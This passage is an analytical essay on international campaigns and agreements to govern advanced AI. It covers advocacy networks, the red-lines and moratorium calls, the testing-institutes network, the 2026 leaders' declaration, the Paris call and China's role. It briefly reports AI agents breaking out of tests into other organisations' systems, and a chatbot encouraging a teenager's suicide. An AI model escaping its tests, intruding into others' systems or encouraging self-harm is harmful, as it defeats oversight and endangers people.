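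Keck and Sikkink expected the boomerang to work only when the allies have something the target wants, such as aid or trade, or when the target cares about its reputation. Campaigns also did better when they concerned bodily harm to vulnerable people and could trace that harm to somebody in a few steps. By that standard, a campaign about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide should spread across borders more easily than one about human extinction.

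American groups that want stricter AI laws fit the beginning of the pattern well, since their president opposes such laws. The end fits less well because the United States, the powerful ally in the Argentine case, is the government that AI campaigners need to influence, and many of the countries that might press it depend on it for defence and technology. A group in a country with no leading lab has a different problem, because its own government may agree with it completely and still have little power over a company in California.

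The labs have also taken their case abroad. An Associated Press report carried by WGAU (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling for an "international forum" to draw up rules at the G7 summit in June 2026, where he also said that safety should not be left to technology companies. In September he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Foreign governments might help a lab restrain its rivals, though it does not need their help to restrain itself.

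### Organisations that choose the causes

The boomerang works only if allies abroad agree to help, and they often decline. Charli Carpenter's *"Lost" Causes* (2014) examines why. A few central organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, receive far more proposals than they can take on. Smaller groups and donors judge which issues are serious by what these organisations choose, so their refusal can keep a cause off the international agenda.

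Carpenter and her colleagues held focus groups with people who worked in these networks. Participants discussed both the merits of each issue and relations among organisations, such as who was proposing the issue and whether it belonged to somebody else's field. Carpenter also studied causes that failed to win adoption, so her work is less prone than most to the selection bias that Siegel warned about.

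One of her cases was weapons that choose their own targets. A group of academics began campaigning against them in 2009, and the large NGOs took little notice. Human Rights Watch published a report on them in late 2012, a coalition of NGOs launched a campaign the following spring, and by the end of 2013 governments had agreed to discuss the weapons at the UN. But they did not agree to ban them. In September 2026, ministers at a forum co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin.

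Carpenter's work suggests that an AI safety demand, such as a moratorium, will stay among specialists until a central human rights or humanitarian organisation adopts it, and will then spread quickly. The history of autonomous weapons suggests that even when NGOs adopt a demand quickly, governments may change little of what they do.

### The divided climate campaign

Jennifer Hadden's *Networks in Contention* (2015) describes a split in the climate campaign. The Climate Action Network, an alliance of NGOs founded in 1989, lobbied delegates inside the UN climate talks. By the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, it had rivals, including Climate Justice Now!, that thought the talks served rich countries and companies. Many of these rivals preferred protest to lobbying.

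Hadden collected data on which organisations worked together, interviewed campaigners and observed them at the talks. She found two clusters with few ties between them. An organisation's position in the network helped predict whether it would protest, even after accounting for its own characteristics. This might have been because like-minded groups chose each other as partners, so in *The Power of Peers* Hadden and Lorien Jasny looked at the order in which organisations protested. Organisations were more likely to protest after their contacts had done so. This makes it more plausible that their contacts influenced them, though the same event could still have provoked both to protest at different times.

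The two camps also affected each other without cooperating. As protesters prepared to march on the conference centre, the summit's organisers restricted access for NGOs and shut out some accredited delegates, including those from Friends of the Earth.

If AI campaigning follows the same course, organisations that deal mostly with labs and governments will ask for tests and standards, while those that deal mostly with rights groups or street campaigners will ask for a halt. Militant action by one camp could also lead officials to stop meeting with the other.

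### Red lines and a moratorium

The French Center for AI Safety and two co-organisers launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025, with 20 partner organisations. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or be used for. It names risks as varied as engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so different kinds of organisation had a reason to support it.

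More than 200 prominent people, ten of them Nobel laureates, signed the call at the start, according to *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia article. The signatories included the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and two former presidents, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed as individuals. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* notes that Altman and Amodei did not sign, although both had backed the earlier statement on extinction risk. The new call was for binding rules, which are much harder for a chief executive to endorse than a statement of concern.

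The text does not specify any red lines. The organisers left them out because they expected that specifying any would make the project fail, and because they could not agree on wording even among themselves. This probably made the call easier to sign, but it also left governments in the same position as Barrett and Dannenberg's players, who failed to cooperate when they did not know where the danger point was.

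Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. By early December 2026, with the deadline less than a month away, governments had not agreed on red lines.

The second call went further, asking for a global moratorium. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* publicised it in September 2026. The figure seems to include both organisations and individuals, so it is not directly comparable with the 313 organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration. One signatory was Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group. Its announcement, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), describes the other signatories as national, regional and international groups. Several of them belong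 to IFEX, a worldwide network of organisations that defend free expression.

IFEX is the kind of central organisation Carpenter had in mind, but support from some of its members is not the same as adoption by the network. No government has since imposed a moratorium, and a Nigerian one would have little effect because no leading lab is based there. Media Rights Agenda would need allies in the United States, and they are having trouble with their own government.

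The two calls look rather like Hadden's two camps. AI safety specialists organised the call for an agreement among governments, and free-expression groups joined the call for a halt. Testing this properly would mean comparing the full lists of signatories and finding out which organisations had worked together beforehand.

There is also evidence against a clean split between safety groups and digital rights groups. When world leaders issued a declaration on AI that month, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a safety think tank, replied in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that countries should hold executives criminally liable for serious harm. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin digital rights group, also wanted prison terms for executives, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports. The two groups made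 much the same demand, whether or not they had discussed it.

### The network of testing institutes

Some governments already work together on AI safety. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, several agreed to form an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, made up of government bodies that test AI models or study how to test them. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists the ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

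*Safer together*, an article from The Future Society published before the network's first meeting, set out what members might gain. If they recognised each other's evaluations, a lab could have a model tested once instead of ten times. Institutes could also specialise and warn each other quickly about accidents. The article also warned that an institute that relied on a partner for critical work would be in trouble if politics ended the partnership.

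Even cooperating institutes have reasons to limit what they share. Adan and colleagues point out that a lab may be less willing to let one institute test its model if nine others will see the results. Some results also bear on national security, such as how much a model helps with cyberattacks. The institutes can exchange testing software and definitions of an accident at little risk, but they have the most reason to withhold the findings that would matter most in an emergency.

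The network has nevertheless done joint work. In one exercise, led by Singapore, members used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test whether the safeguards of two AI models held up equally well in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that the safeguards did not always do so. Nine of the ten founding members took part, all but the United States. The exercise could go ahead without it because both models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run them.

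In 2025 the British and American institutes and their international network dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the narrower purpose of improving testing methods, with each government left to decide what to do about the results. This may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, because institutes can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skills even if their governments disagree about regulating it.

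The partnership proved fragile in 2026 in just the way *Safer together* had warned it might. The Trump administration barred American labs from giving Britain's institute early access to their models, and lifted the ban on 11 October, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Britain probably has the world's most experienced government testers, but during the ban they could not see unreleased American models. Without the United States, the other nine members can study open models but not the most advanced closed ones.

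### The leaders' declaration

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It followed a summer in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

News reports and campaigners give different totals for the signatories. The text has 22 names, but two are the president and prime minister of Finland and one is the president of the European Commission, so the signatories represent 20 countries and the Commission. Aguirre's institute counted 22 countries, apparently by counting names. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* has the right total but calls Singapore the only Asian country involved, although its list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

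Eleven of the countries are European. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. No Latin American country signed, and neither did the United States, China, Britain or France.

The leaders asked companies to allow independent evaluation and mandatory tests before release, and asked governments to share reports of serious accidents. They also wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed certain thresholds. These thresholds resemble the red lines proposed a year earlier, but that campaign may not be why the leaders included them, since the summer's breaches gave them a reason of their own. Like the red lines, the thresholds are undefined.

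Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Both the United States and the Soviet Union belonged to that agency when it began work in 1957, but an AI agency founded by these 20 countries would have no authority to inspect any of the leading American or Chinese labs.

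AlgorithmWatch objected for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He thought the European Union and the United States could already restrain them by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. His argument is strong for the next year or two, though it depends on the US government choosing to prosecute. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also told Reuters in October that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. About 400 scientists from 34 countries disagreed, and a few days later called for an international body to oversee how labs contain dangerous models and to keep a register of accidents.

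### The Paris call

The leaders' declaration had no companies among its signatories. President Emmanuel Macron of France brought some in on 9 November with the Paris call for AI safety and security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the first signatories, as announced by the Canadian prime minister's office:

| | Signatories |
|---|---|
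| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Civil society | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

Five of the six governments had already signed the leaders' declaration, so France was the only new signatory among them. Most of the ten companies are much smaller than the leading American labs, and BetaKit noted that Google and Meta were missing, as were the US and Chinese governments.

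Several governments took part in the meeting but were not among the six. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary among the participants. This may explain why Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* counted Japan as an endorser. Although Britain was not on the Paris list, three days later it promised closer work with Norway on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

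The companies promised to report known risks in their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage. Together they agreed to develop a common way of evaluating models, drawing on the renamed network of institutes, and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository.

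The French presidency presented the Paris call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response. That is somewhat overstated, since sixteen companies had made joint safety commitments at Seoul in 2024. The Paris call could still add something new through its repository. If companies publish test results in the same format, readers will easily see a gap in one company's results. Such gaps were not easy to see in the Seoul signatories' safety policies, because each company wrote its own.

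The French communiqué set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that voluntary promises of this kind had not worked before. Canada is also an awkward enforcer because, shortly before signing alongside Cohere, it announced a $1.6 billion investment in the company.

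The four civil society signatories suggest that access goes mainly to specialist organisations. LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect specialise in AI safety, and Ifri is a French foreign-policy think tank. None is a union, a church or a mass-membership group. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, signed the red lines call, and Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, also founded The Future Society, which helped to organise it. In Hadden's terms, the four would be insiders, and insiders can lose credibility with other campaigners if the companies they signed with break their promises.

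### China

China has more reason to join some of these efforts than its absence suggests. Both China and the United States signed the declaration at Britain's first AI safety summit in 2023. In February 2025, China was among the more than 50 countries, listed by the Prime Minister of Canada, that signed the Paris AI summit's statement. The United States and Britain refused. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain found that the text was too vague on global governance and did not address national security, and that Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation.

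| | Governments | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI summit, November 2023 | 28 and the European Union | Signed | Signed |
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | More than 50 | Refused | Signed |
| Leaders' declaration, September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 6 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Fewer governments signed the texts that came closer to directing what labs do. But four texts are too few to establish a pattern, and the two from 2026 are still open for signature.

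*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes several proposals by Chinese officials, including a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and recommends a system centred on the UN. The report came from a working group of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI company MiniMax, as well as academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil, but none of the leading American labs.

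The report treats export controls and "technological blockades" as obstacles to cooperation. American officials tend to see the same controls as a safety measure because they limit a rival's access to chips. The choice of forum is also disputed. Every country has a seat at the UN, whereas the network of institutes began with ten members that had chosen one another. A Chinese official can reasonably ask why China should adopt standards written by a group that did not invite it. American officials can reply that UN talks are slow and that sharing details of dangerous models with every government would be reckless.

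Senior researchers from China and Western countries have kept talking through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the first meeting, held near Oxford, they described AI safety as a global public good and called for an international process to coordinate work on advanced AI (IDAIS 2023). At the next, in Beijing in March 2024, they named specific red lines, such as AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. The organisers of the 2025 call could not do this, perhaps because they lacked the scientists' advantages of a small group of a few dozen people, several days together and no need for governments to sign.

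A well-known precedent is the first Pugwash conference, which gathered 22 scientists from ten countries in 1957 to discuss nuclear risks, according to New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024). Scientists on both sides of the Cold War came to understand each other's technical arguments. They could not make their governments ready to negotiate, but this understanding helped once the governments were.

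These dialogues are thin bridges, good for passing on information, including the news that people on the other side are worried too. Slowing down is a complex contagion, which people take up only after seeing several others do so. The head of a Chinese lab would want to see rival labs slow down, and a statement signed by a handful of professors would not be enough. A wider bridge would need ties between institutions. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting Chinese university centres and technical organisations to the institutes' network as observers or associates, so that they could join particular projects without seeing everything. Officials could add ties too. Senior American and Chinese representatives pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September 2026, according to The Straits Times. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reports that Canada's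 prime minister, Mark Carney, whose government signed both of that autumn's texts, urged both powers to work together on regulation.

Critics often call a pact without China pointless because it is not global. This objection is correct about a slowdown but much weaker for other kinds of cooperation. If American labs held back and Chinese labs did not, the American labs would give up part of their lead and the danger would still arrive from elsewhere. But six governments that warn each other about a rogue AI agent are safer even if a seventh stays silent. Evaluators can also test China's open-weight models without China's permission, as METR has done.

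The United States is missing as well as China, and each country can use the other's refusal as an excuse. A coalition of smaller countries cannot settle this, but it could prepare tests and inspection methods that each might trust more than anything the other designed.

### Leverage without the leading powers

Countries without leading labs may still influence them because the labs want to sell to customers there. At the conference reported by El Cronista, supporters of regulation argued that training an advanced model costs too much for companies to build a separate one for each jurisdiction, so they will build one that meets the strictest rules and sell it everywhere. If so, a coalition that wins strict rules in one country could change how labs in California behave, even without US federal action.

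A coalition's success depends on what it demands. Suppose a lab earns 100 from a model, including 25 from coalition countries, and the coalition shuts out any company that does not comply.

| Demand | Cost to the lab | Profit if it complies | Profit if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests before release | 10 | 90 | 75 |
| Much slower development | 40 | 60 | 75 |

The lab accepts the tests and rejects the slowdown. In general, it will comply only if doing so costs less than the coalition's market is worth to it. The six governments behind the Paris call represent about 7 per cent of the world economy. If a lab's profits from each country were proportional to the size of that country's economy, those six could not impose even the tests by themselves. The European Union, at roughly a sixth of the world economy, could impose the tests but not the slowdown.

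A lab can avoid applying the strictest country's rules everywhere by releasing the same model later in some countries, or without certain features. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about regulation. It could do this at little cost because it did not have to train a new model. This example weakens the argument that the strictest rule always spreads to other countries.

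The coalition also has to threaten to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Aguirre wants every country to exclude them, but neither the leaders' declaration nor the Paris call says that any government will. Governments may hesitate because their own businesses and hospitals would lose access to the best models.

Some smaller countries hold a stronger position in the AI supply chain than in the AI market. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. But ASML relies on American components, which gives the United States a say in its exports, and the Dutch government would put its most valuable company at risk by using this leverage. The Netherlands could therefore use it more credibly to support an agreement the United States already wants than to act against an American lab.

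Mid-sized economies could also stop depending on the leaders by developing advanced AI together, as Bengio and others urged in November 2025. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), they warned that countries unable to build such models would have to choose between dependence and weakness. A jointly owned lab would give its members expertise, a model to test and a place in any negotiation among developers. It would also add a competitor to the race, and its owners would have to decide whether to hold back when other developers did not.
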